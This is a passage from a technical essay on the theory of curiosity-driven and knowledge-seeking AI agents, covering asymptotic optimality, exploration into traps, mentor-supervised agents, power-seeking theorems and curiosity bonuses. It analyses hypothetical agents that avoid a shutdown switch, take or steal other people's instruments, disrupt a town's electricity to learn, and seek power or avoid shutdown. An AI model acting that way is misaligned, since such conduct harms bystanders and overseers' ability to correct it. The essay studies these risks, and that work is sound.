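The Square-KSA's attraction to death therefore depends on how one interprets the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have settled this. They say ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and someone might find a philosophically justified way to normalise the mixture. An agent with a normalised mixture would neither seek nor avoid this kind of death.

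The agent could model a power switch without any missing probability, by giving weight to an ordinary environment in which flipping the switch leads to the same blank percept forever. The KL-KSA values those blank percepts at 0, the same as death. The Square-KSA would value each of them at −1 once it could predict them, so it would try to stay on. Martin and colleagues' equivalence between the two kinds of death does not cover this case, because it requires the state after death to score zero.

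## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

Orseau et al. claim that the KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, such as a switch that leads to the same blank percept forever. If every remaining candidate environment predicts a blank percept, seeing it cannot change the agent's beliefs. The agent might still choose to enter a trap that played an endless film about the rest of the world, because the film could keep changing its beliefs.

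A knowledge-seeking agent can avoid only the traps it suspects, and it weighs the risk of a suspected trap against what it might learn by taking that risk.

### Risking destruction for information

Suppose the agent can learn 10 bits within its horizon if it stays where it is, while an archive across a bridge would teach it 100. It cannot come back, and if the bridge collapses it will receive nothing but blank percepts. In some of its candidate environments the bridge collapses, and in the rest it stands. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives to a collapse, and $H(q)$ the entropy of an event with that probability. Crossing is then worth

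$$V=H(q)+100\,(1-q).$$

The first term is there because the agent finds out whether the bridge stands as soon as it tries to cross.

| Probability of collapse | Value of crossing (bits) | Value of staying (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0 | 10 | Cross |
| 90% | 10.5 | 10 | Cross |
| 95% | 5.3 | 10 | Stay |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | Stay |

The agent refuses to cross the bridge if destruction is certain, but crosses if the chance of destruction is 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, it expects exactly 10 bits from the archive, the same as from staying. It crosses because it also expects 0.47 bits from finding out whether the bridge will kill it.

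This assumes that the agent must choose at once. If the bridge stays open, a patient agent can first learn everything on its own side, and then it has no information left to lose there. At that point, even with a 99 per cent chance of collapse, crossing is worth 1.08 bits and staying is worth zero. The agent is cautious only to protect what it can still learn, so it becomes less cautious as the safe information runs out.

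A wrong belief is just as dangerous. An agent that thinks a rotten bridge has only a 1 per cent chance of collapsing will cross it. This is consistent with the KL-KSA's convergence theorem, because once the agent is trapped, every policy does equally badly.

### BayesExp and its bursts of curiosity

In his doctoral thesis of 2013, Tor Lattimore added a knowledge-seeker to AIXI to keep it from giving up exploration too early. The combined agent, BayesExp, has a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero as the agent ages. As Leike and Hutter describe it, the agent works as follows:

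1. It finds its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of its discount weight.
2. It calculates the most information it could expect to gain within that horizon.
3. If the answer exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it acts as a KL-KSA for the whole horizon and ignores reward.
4. Otherwise it takes a single step as AIXI would, and starts again.

With a discount factor of 0.9, bursts last 22 steps at a threshold of 0.1 and 44 steps at a threshold of 0.01. After two results of 1 from the test that distinguishes environment C from environment D, the agent has 0.095 bits of uncertainty left. At a threshold of 0.1, no plan can trigger a burst, so the agent pursues reward. Once the threshold has fallen to 0.05, the remaining uncertainty is enough to trigger a burst of tests.

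BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable stochastic environment, meaning that the gap between its value and the best achievable value, averaged over time, goes to zero. The agent pursues reward only when it has little left to learn. Its mixture then predicts the results of all its options well, so its choice is close to the best one. The share of time it spends on bursts of exploration goes to zero, so the average gap does too.

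The guarantee requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. A fixed discount factor meets this condition, but harmonic and power discounts, which make an agent look further ahead as it ages, do not. Leike and Hutter also show that a version using slightly suboptimal plans keeps the guarantee and is limit-computable.

A guarantee that holds in the limit does not show how long the learning takes. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) bounds the sample complexity of an algorithm that combines the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one. Sample complexity is roughly the number of steps on which the algorithm does noticeably worse than it could. The bounds are the best possible for the worst case in a very general class of environments, and the algorithm adapts when the environment is easier.

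### Inq and its expeditions

Each burst makes BayesExp ignore reward for an entire horizon, so its value drops every time one begins. The agent can still do well on average, but it cannot meet the strong standard, which requires the gap itself to go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can meet the strong standard covers only agents that never choose at random. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) get around this proof by having the agent explore at random. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops.

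Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), plans what they call expeditions. An $m$-step expedition is the plan that maximises expected information gain over the next $m$ steps. At every step the agent does the following:

1. For each length $m$, it finds the best expedition that could start now. It also keeps track of expeditions that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago.
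2. It takes the next action of the $m$-step expedition that started $k$ steps ago with probability
$$\rho_{m,k}=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,G_{m,k}\Big\},$$
where $G_{m,k}$ is the information gain expected from that expedition at its start and $\eta$ is a constant.
3. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that maximises expected reward under its mixture.

The fractions are upper limits that add up to exactly one over all lengths and starting times. A one-step expedition gets at most 1/2, and each of the two possible two-step expeditions gets at most 1/12. Because the agent isn't committed to finishing an expedition, it has to draw the same one again at every step. It therefore deliberately completes a given two-step expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 144, and a three-step one with at most 1 in 46,656. Redrawing keeps the agent from being locked into long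 expeditions, which would make its value plummet infinitely often, as happens with BayesExp.

Inq's value converges to the best achievable value with probability one in every computable stochastic environment. The proof requires a prior with finite entropy and a bounded horizon, which means the agent must not become ever more farsighted. The usual universal prior has infinite entropy, so Cohen and his co-authors replace its weights $2^{-K}$ with weights proportional to $2^{-K(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$, which makes the entropy finite.

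The proof resembles the convergence argument for the KL-KSA. As long as an expedition's expected information gain stays above a fixed threshold, Inq has at least some fixed chance of completing it. The total information to be gained is finite, so the expected gain must fall toward zero, and the probability of exploring falls with it. By then the mixture predicts the results of every plan well, so the plan with the highest expected reward is nearly the best. No computable agent can have this guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can either.

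Experiments compared Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, an older method in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The three agents performed about equally well over 50 runs in 10-by-10 mazes with one reward dispenser, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling in 20-by-20 mazes. When the Thompson sampler drew an environment whose dispenser lay beyond its six-step planning range, it moved at random, while the other two always had a reason to visit new tiles.

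None of these mazes contained a trap, and Inq's design raises concerns about environments that do. A one-step expedition counts only the information in the next percept. By that measure, crossing the doubtful bridge at a 90 per cent chance of collapse is worth 0.47 bits and ranks above a safe test worth 0.4 bits, even with no archive on the other side. The measure leaves out the other 10 bits that the agent could still learn. Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge that their guarantee does not exclude disaster, since an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives a reward of 0 ever after is asymptotically optimal.

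### Destruction or incapacity

A year later, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then for any event, with probability one, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Such an agent is therefore either destroyed or its own destruction becomes inaccessible to it, which they call incapacitation.

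The theorem depends on one condition, the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and under this assumption no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not eventually take up nearly all of its effective horizon.

The proof rests on a result called the "Try Everything" Lemma. Suppose an agent repeatedly comes to a frozen river that it can cross in one step, and the ice breaks one time in a hundred. The agent crosses three times and then never again. Consider a jackpot environment that is identical to the true one except that a fourth crossing would lead to a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the true environment is computable, so is this one, because it only adds a counter.

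The agent never crosses a fourth time, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the jackpot environment, however, crossing has a value of 1 every time the agent reaches the river. The No Heaven Assumption implies that the value of its actual behaviour stays below 1 by an amount that does not shrink to zero. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the jackpot environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to any other number of crossings, and Cohen and colleagues extend it one step at a time to longer courses of action.

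The agent must therefore cross infinitely often. It survives a hundred crossings with probability 0.37 and a thousand with probability about 1 in 23,000, and in the long run it drowns with probability one. This holds even if the agent thinks the jackpot is unlikely, because the guarantee covers every computable environment, and no amount of evidence can rule out a world that differs from the familiar one only on the next attempt.

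The conclusion is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent. Either the event happens or opportunities for it stop arising with any steady frequency. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling satisfy the lemma, even in environments that violate the No Heaven Assumption.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing the possibility by jumping.

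"Incapacitated" covers a wide range of outcomes. Cohen and his co-authors defend the word by arguing that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, cannot lose the ability to destroy itself without losing most of its other abilities. They concede that the word does not fit a program that only plays chess. An agent in a well-padded laboratory could satisfy the theorem without coming to any harm. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the destruction may come too late to matter to anyone. But it holds for any event, so an agent that tries everything will also eventually cause any damage to its surroundings that it remains able to cause.

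Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves without such an assumption that the sampler's value converges, but needs one to show that its regret grows more slowly than time. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Theorists already knew that agents designed to keep regret low fall into traps where traps exist. The 2020 theorem is stronger because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, since it ignores whatever the agent has already lost.

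AIXI escapes the theorem because it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and his co-authors illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent gives a probability of one half to its never paying at all. On the first step, trying action 1 gives an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

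$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops. Orseau counted this kind of surrender as a defect of AIXI. In a world with traps it may be what keeps the agent alive.

### Whether the theorem reaches a pure knowledge-seeker

The theorem concerns convergence to the best achievable reward, so it does not cover the KL-KSA, which does not seek reward and values a jackpot only as something to learn about. Cohen et al. do not extend their result to the KL-KSA, but an informal argument from its own convergence property leads to much the same conclusion.

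In a variant of the frozen river example, an unfamiliar percept replaces the jackpot. The agent has crossed three times, and the altered environment differs from the true one only in producing this percept after a fourth crossing. No other experiment can therefore change the ratio of the two environments' probabilities. If the altered environment's program is ten bits longer, the ratio stays at 1 to 1,024 for as long as the agent does not cross again. An agent that is sure of everything else therefore expects to gain about 0.011 bits from a fourth crossing, however long it waits.

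But the value of the KL-KSA's best plan goes to zero, so a plan worth 0.011 bits cannot stay open forever, and the agent eventually crosses. The fifth crossing and each later one have their own altered environments, each with some positive weight, so the agent keeps crossing until the ice breaks.

The argument assumes a fixed discount factor, a prior that covers all computable environments, and a river that the agent keeps coming back to. Without the universal prior, the conclusion can fail. If the agent considers only a few candidate environments and they all agree about the ice, it learns nothing by crossing and can stay on the bank forever, as long as tests there are still informative. Orseau et al.'s claim about traps is safest for agents like this. A universal agent is never quite certain that something is a trap, so it avoids a suspected trap only by leaving it until last.

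The No Heaven Assumption is not needed here, because the information left for the agent to gain shrinks in any environment. The KL-KSA does at least take its risks in a sensible order, because it counts everything it could no longer learn as a loss from dying. Inq does not do this in its one-step expeditions.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and his co-authors conclude that designers should ask for less. In place of optimal performance, they propose that an agent should eventually do at least as well as some trusted mentor, and that the mentor should do the exploring. They had already built an agent on this plan. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI, whose life consists of episodes of fixed length. Before each episode it proceeds as follows:

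1. It calculates how much it would expect to learn, about both the environment and the mentor's habits, if a human mentor chose all the actions in the episode.
2. It multiplies this number by a constant $\eta$ and hands the episode to the mentor with the resulting probability, or for certain if the product exceeds 1.
3. Otherwise it takes the environment it considers most probable and maximises the reward it expects there within the episode.

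With $\eta=0.1$, the agent asks for help one time in ten when it expects to learn 1 bit, and always when it expects to learn 10. The information it gains on average in an episode is at least the probability $p$ of asking times the expected gain from asking, and so at least $p^2/\eta$. The total cannot exceed its initial uncertainty $H$, so by the agent's own expectation

$$\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;\eta H.$$

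If the agent starts with 100 bits of uncertainty, it should expect no more than 40 episodes in which the chance of calling the mentor is one half or higher. The actual number can be larger if the agent's prior gave little weight to the truth, but is still finite. The paper also proves that in the long run the agent collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both results require that the agent's candidates include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that its priors have finite entropy.

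The 2020 paper introduces a relative of BoMAI called Mentee, which has no episodes. Mentee uses nearly the same formula as Inq to decide when to defer, but its expeditions consist of the mentor's likely actions instead of the most informative ones. If its effective horizon is bounded, its probability of deferring goes to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. It does not try everything, because it needs accurate beliefs only about what the mentor would do and what it does itself.

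To test this, Cohen and colleagues put traps into the 10-by-10 maze. Each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, and deferred to it on only about 7 per cent of steps. The test shows the mechanism works in the most favourable case, when the mentor already knows about every danger.

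A mentor could also watch and veto dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and his co-authors prefer this when the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes less, but they doubt that a mentor always can. A mentor may never carry out a long, disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and still fail to recognise it when an agent begins it.

Neither arrangement makes the agent safe overall. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it learns little about places the mentor avoids. Leaving exploration to a mentor suits a reward-seeker, which needs only enough knowledge to do its job, but it would leave a pure knowledge-seeker with nothing to do, since all its actions are exploration.

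## Whether seeking information leads to seeking control

A knowledge-seeking agent that explores on its own may find that the best laboratories belong to someone else. Whether it would take over those laboratories depends on how much it values extra experiments and whether its utility function penalizes the takeover.

### The value of more experiments

Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans open to the agent, and $V(\pi)$ the information it expects to gain from plan $\pi$ within its horizon. Suppose the agent acquires an instrument that makes new plans possible and leaves the old ones as they were. The new set $\Pi'$ contains $\Pi$, so

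$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi).$$

The agent can always leave the instrument in its case, so its best plan cannot get worse.

The same is true of any utility function, including reward, but extra data more often have positive value for a knowledge-seeker. A reward-seeker gains from a free reading only if the reading could change what it does. The KL-KSA gains whenever it would learn something about its environment from the reading that it could not learn from its other percepts, even if it never acts on what it learns.

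Aslanides and colleagues define a knowledge-seeking agent's utility as information gain alone, so harm to other people matters to the agent only through its effect on what the agent can learn. An agent studying a town would have a reason to keep the town running, but it would also have a reason to cut off the electricity for a day if its candidate environments predicted different responses from the residents.

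In the earlier example, the agent can tell environments C and D apart with a test that gives the right answer with probability 0.9. A neighbour has a better instrument, which is right with probability 0.99. Fetching it takes one step and teaches the agent nothing. The table shows the agent's choice when it has two steps left, with all values in bits.

| Test results so far | Remaining uncertainty | Two ordinary tests | Fetch the instrument and test once | Advantage of fetching |
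|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.742 | 0.919 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.082 |
| 1, 1 | 0.095 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.015 |

The agent fetches the instrument in every row, and the figures are the same if the neighbour is using it. The agent is indifferent between asking for the instrument and stealing it if both take equally long and lead to the same readings.

The advantage of fetching falls to less than a tenth of its initial size as the agent's uncertainty runs out. A universal prior has infinite entropy, but an agent with 256 possible percepts can still learn at most 8 bits per step. Once the agent is learning at close to that rate, it has little use for more equipment.

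Control that yields no new data is worth nothing to the KL-KSA. If it has a panel of 256 switches, each of which lights a different lamp, and already knows the wiring, it has complete control of the lamps but nothing to learn from them. A Shannon-KSA whose screen already shows the strongest possible noise also has no use for other instruments. It still has a reason to protect the screen and, as in Ring and Orseau's model of mortality, its own program.

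The inequality also depends on the old plans remaining available. If the neighbour responds to the theft by locking every other room, the agent has exchanged its old plans for new ones that may be worth less. The argument gives the agent a reason to seek access, but whether it also gives a reason for conflict depends on how other people would react.

### What Orseau drew from the model

Orseau placed his agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction uses a universal mixture only to predict, so it cannot act to acquire anything. The knowledge-seeker acts, as AIXI does, but to gain knowledge rather than reward. In the journal version, Orseau again gave its goal as "to entirely explore its world in an optimal way". Exploring a world entirely would require a great deal of access to it.

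Orseau emphasised consequences for the agent itself, which needs no teacher and cannot satisfy its goal with invented data. He also told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking unifies epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals). Obtaining a telescope is a step towards this agent's final goal, just as earning money is for someone who wants to be rich. Neither resources nor the interests of other people come up in the interview.

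### Control as a goal in itself

A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to acquire instruments, so it has a reason to seek control as a means to information. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that universal agents seek power as a direct result of curiosity, as well as to gain reward.

Their argument uses empowerment, a measure of control that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Write $z$ for the agent's next few actions and $x$ for what follows. Empowerment is

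$$\max_{p(z)} I(z;x),$$

the most that the outcome could reveal about which actions the agent took, over all ways of choosing them. The panel of switches gives the agent 8 bits of empowerment, because each of its 256 actions has a recognisable result. An agent that can only watch the sky has none.

Like empowerment, information gain is a mutual information, but between the percepts and the unknown environment. The KL-KSA assigns zero value to the panel and positive value to an unfamiliar sky, while empowerment ranks the panel higher. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* treats the two as separate motivations, and a designer could give the same agent either one.

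Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way of approximating AIXI without searching through every possible future. Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour. It keeps a mixture $\zeta$ of policies and gives more weight to those that predicted its past actions well. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts. If $Q(h,a)$ is that expected reward, Hayashi and Takahashi's version maximises

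$$Q(h,a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ is a constant.

The paper describes the second term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but it also notes that the original agent has $\lambda=0$, so the term is the paper's own addition. The term is meant to move $\zeta$ towards the optimal policy, but it has the wrong sign for this when $\lambda$ is positive. Suppose the optimal policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the mixture $\zeta$ gives it 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the term lowers that action's score by 0.59 and raises the score of the only alternative by 1.61. The appendix makes $\lambda$ positive in one passage and negative in another.

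The next step connects this term to empowerment. Leaving out the averaging over histories, they write

$$\text{variational empowerment}=-\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)+I(z;x).$$

As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment too.

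Removing the divergence does not give the agent more control. Variational empowerment is an estimate of the mutual information, and the divergence is the amount by which that estimate falls short, so removing it only makes the estimate accurate. A prisoner whose actions have no effect has zero empowerment, and if he learns to predict his own behaviour perfectly, the estimate will correctly be zero.

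Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation of this formula also has a problem. Mutual information compares the probability of an action given the outcome with its probability before the outcome is known. In place of the first probability, they use the one the policy gave the action before any outcome was available. In a one-step plan, this makes the two probabilities the same, so the mutual information comes out as zero however much control the agent has.

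The paper's limit argument also does not establish that the divergence vanishes. The paper argues that $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\zeta)$ goes to zero because Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. But when $\lambda=0$, as in the original agent, the product is zero whatever the divergence. The same problem arises if the designer gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, which the paper allows. Two policies can also perform equally well while acting differently. If two buttons give the same reward, an optimal policy may always press the left one while the mixture presses each with equal probability. The divergence then stays at 1 bit forever, with no loss of reward.

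*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that Self-AIXI's value eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable, without the strong ad hoc assumptions that Kim and Lee say the original proof needed. The result does not concern Self-AIXI's control over the environment.

Hayashi and Takahashi base their account of curiosity on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called free energy. In their version, free energy is the agent's prediction error minus its variational empowerment. Neither term measures a change in the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. Minimising prediction error can even hinder learning, as with the prediction-seeker that jumps into a trap. What they call curiosity therefore differs from the KL-KSA's goal, and the preference for control comes from the empowerment term they included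 in the objective.

Their illustration has the same difficulty. An agent chooses between a region where it has many possible actions and partial knowledge, and one where it has fewer actions and less information. They expect an empowerment-seeker to prefer the first. But the regions differ in both control and knowledge, so the agent's choice would not show which of the two it was seeking. Given a choice between the panel of familiar switches and a window onto an unfamiliar street, the KL-KSA would choose the window.

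The paper has no experiments, and Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual. They still extend their warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. I think the concern is reasonable, but the value of extra experiments to such an agent is a better reason for it than their derivation.

### Power-seeking theorems for reward

Hayashi and Takahashi contrast their claim with a better-known result about reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, which can see the current state and acts optimally. They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of possible reward functions, of the best value the agent could achieve from there. (They subtract the reward for the state it starts in and rescale the result.)

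Suppose an agent can go left to a single state, where it must stay forever, or right, where it can choose between two such states. If the states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the left branch has a power of 1/2 and the right branch has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. The rewards 0, 1/2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Four of these put the highest reward on the right, so an agent that maximizes long-run reward goes right in most cases.

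Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to generalise this. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, and the agent cannot reach the same states by some other route, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as the second. Similarly, agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time tend to end up where they have more long-run options. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

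"Most" here means that every rearrangement of a reward function is counted equally, though Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. The proofs cover optimal policies, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies in one chapter.

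None of this transfers directly to a knowledge-seeker, because Turner and colleagues attach a fixed reward to each state, whereas an agent may learn a great deal on its first visit to a library and nothing on its second. Including the agent's beliefs in the state would give each step a definite information gain. But rearranging those gains would reward the agent for steps from which it learned nothing, so most rearrangements would no longer describe a knowledge-seeker.

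The theorem about average reward gives even less guidance. An agent that starts with finite uncertainty can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total. Averaged over unlimited time, its gain per step is zero under every plan, including immediate shutdown, so the agent has no preference for the larger set of final states.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it helps much in predicting what agents will do, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

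A knowledge-seeker's goal is known, so one can rank its options by how much information they offer without first ranking them by power. Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power also makes sense for such an agent, because that power would put nearly every possible experiment within its reach. The agent would therefore have a reason to take it if it could do so with little effort and without destroying what it wanted to study.

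This is much weaker than a prediction that the agent would disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such predictions require a strong version of the claim that different goals lead to the same means, and that none of the leading arguments for the claim establishes a version that strong. The inequality for extra experiments doesn't either, because it implies that having additional access is never worse than not having it, but not that the agent would give up much to get it.

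### An experiment that costs control

The most informative action can also leave the agent with less control. Suppose a space probe orbits a moon whose ice has one of sixteen equally likely compositions. Its thruster has eight settings, each with a different and fully predictable result, so the probe has 3 bits of empowerment at each step. From orbit, it can learn only whether the composition is among the first eight or the last eight. If it flies through a plume of ice, it will learn the exact composition but use up all its fuel, after which it can only drift and observe.

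| Plan | Information gained (bits) | Empowerment afterwards (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in orbit | 1 | 3 |
| Fly through the plume | 4 | 0 |

If the KL-KSA has nothing else to learn within its horizon, it flies through the plume, whereas an agent that maximises its future empowerment stays in orbit and never finds out what the ice is made of.

The KL-KSA would save its fuel if it could use the fuel to reach a second moon and learn 5 bits there. It would keep control of the thruster to gain those 5 bits, and after arriving it would burn the last of the fuel for any additional information, however little.

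## Noise and curiosity bonuses in neural networks

The KL-KSA determines an experiment's expected information gain by comparing the predictions of its candidate environments. A neural network that learns to predict its surroundings usually has a single set of weights, which gives one prediction for each action. It has no alternative candidates to compare and no posterior, so engineers have to build a substitute for information gain, mostly from the network's prediction errors.

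They pay this substitute to the agent as a curiosity bonus. If the task gives a reward $r_{\text{task}}$, the agent learns by trial and error to collect

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\beta\,b,$$

where $b$ is the bonus and $\beta$ sets its weight. Some experiments leave out the task reward altogether. Many of the bonuses in use resemble either the Shannon-KSA or the KL-KSA.

### Paying for prediction error

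Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent's reward should be its own prediction error. Deepak Pathak and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 with a bonus that measures the error in learned features. Write $s$ for what the agent sees before action $a$, $s'$ for what it sees afterwards, $\phi$ for a network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers, and $\hat\phi$ for the prediction of that list. The bonus is

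$$b=\lVert \phi(s')-\hat\phi(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats this bonus as a case of surprisal, $-\log p(\phi(s')\mid s,a)$, in which the network predicts a bell curve of fixed width. Surprisal is also the Shannon-KSA's utility for a single percept, but the Shannon-KSA takes the probability from its mixture instead of a network.

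The bonus has the Shannon-KSA's defect too. If $f$ is the network's prediction and $m$ the true average outcome, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s'-f\rVert^2=\lVert m-f\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert s'-m\rVert^2.$$

When a curiosity bonus is the network's squared prediction error, part of it comes from the network's ignorance, which training can reduce, and the rest comes from noise. A pixel that is randomly 0 or 1 with equal probability yields a bonus of 0.25 every time the agent observes it, even if the network has correctly learned to predict 0.5.

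Pathak and colleagues tried to keep noise out of the features. They trained $\phi$ by having the network infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. The features should then describe only what the agent can affect, so the agent would get no bonus for watching traffic outside a window, for example. But the features may also omit important things the agent cannot affect immediately.

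Burda and colleagues trained agents in 48 Atari games with prediction error as their only reward. With features like these, the agents outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the games, compared with 70 per cent using features from an untrained random network. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of agents getting stuck at noise in these games, so they built an environment to provoke it.

### The noisy television

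The environment was a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents with no curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, both with random features and with features trained to describe what the agent can affect. Some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. Burda and colleagues report these results as learning curves and give no summary score.

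The Shannon-KSA would never leave a sufficiently random screen, but these agents also had a reason to leave, because they were rewarded for reaching the goal. The experiment therefore shows that the screen strongly distracts them, but not that it would hold them permanently. Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) that Pathak's features fail when there is a remote control, because the agent can then affect the random images.

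Another bonus from 2018, random network distillation (RND), removes noise from the thing the agent has to predict. A fixed random network $g$ turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat g$ learns to copy it:

$$b=\lVert g(s')-\hat g(s')\rVert^2.$$

The same image always gives the same $g(s')$, so the bonus fades for familiar images. But static produces a new image every time, and RND measures only how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the agent can learn anything from it. A visit count has the same weakness if every new image counts as a new place, because a typical bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ then stays at its maximum.

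In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an RND agent in a different maze with a television was drawn to the screen. Adding a memory that rewarded only new kinds of surprise made the agent use the television less often. Of the curiosity methods tested, only the one with this memory beat an agent with no bonus, and the improvement was moderate (0.9 against 0.85).

### Paying for information

VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, is closer to the KL-KSA. It keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights $\theta$ and pays for the change that each transition causes. With $h$ for the history so far,

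$$b=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid h,a,s')\,\|\,p(\theta\mid h)\big).$$

The weights take the place of candidate environments. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that VIME can calculate its bonus only after observing $s'$ and that its learner does not use the bonus to plan several steps ahead. An exact distribution over the weights of a large network also takes too much computation, so VIME uses an approximation, which a training step can change without improving the network's predictions.

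An alternative is to train several networks on the same data from different starting weights, and to treat each as a candidate. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the expected information gain is

$$b=H\Big(\frac1M\sum_i p_i(s'\mid s,a)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_i H\big(p_i(s'\mid s,a)\big).$$

The same subtraction makes the KL-KSA ignore static, except that here the candidates are $M$ equally weighted networks. The agent can calculate the result before acting, so it can plan with it. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) plans towards places where its ensemble's predictions differ.

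An ensemble is a very short list of hypotheses. With five networks, the bonus can never exceed $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, however much there is to learn. The networks may also all make the same wrong prediction, and then the bonus is zero. The KL-KSA's convergence argument requires the true environment to be among its candidates, but nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close to the true environment.

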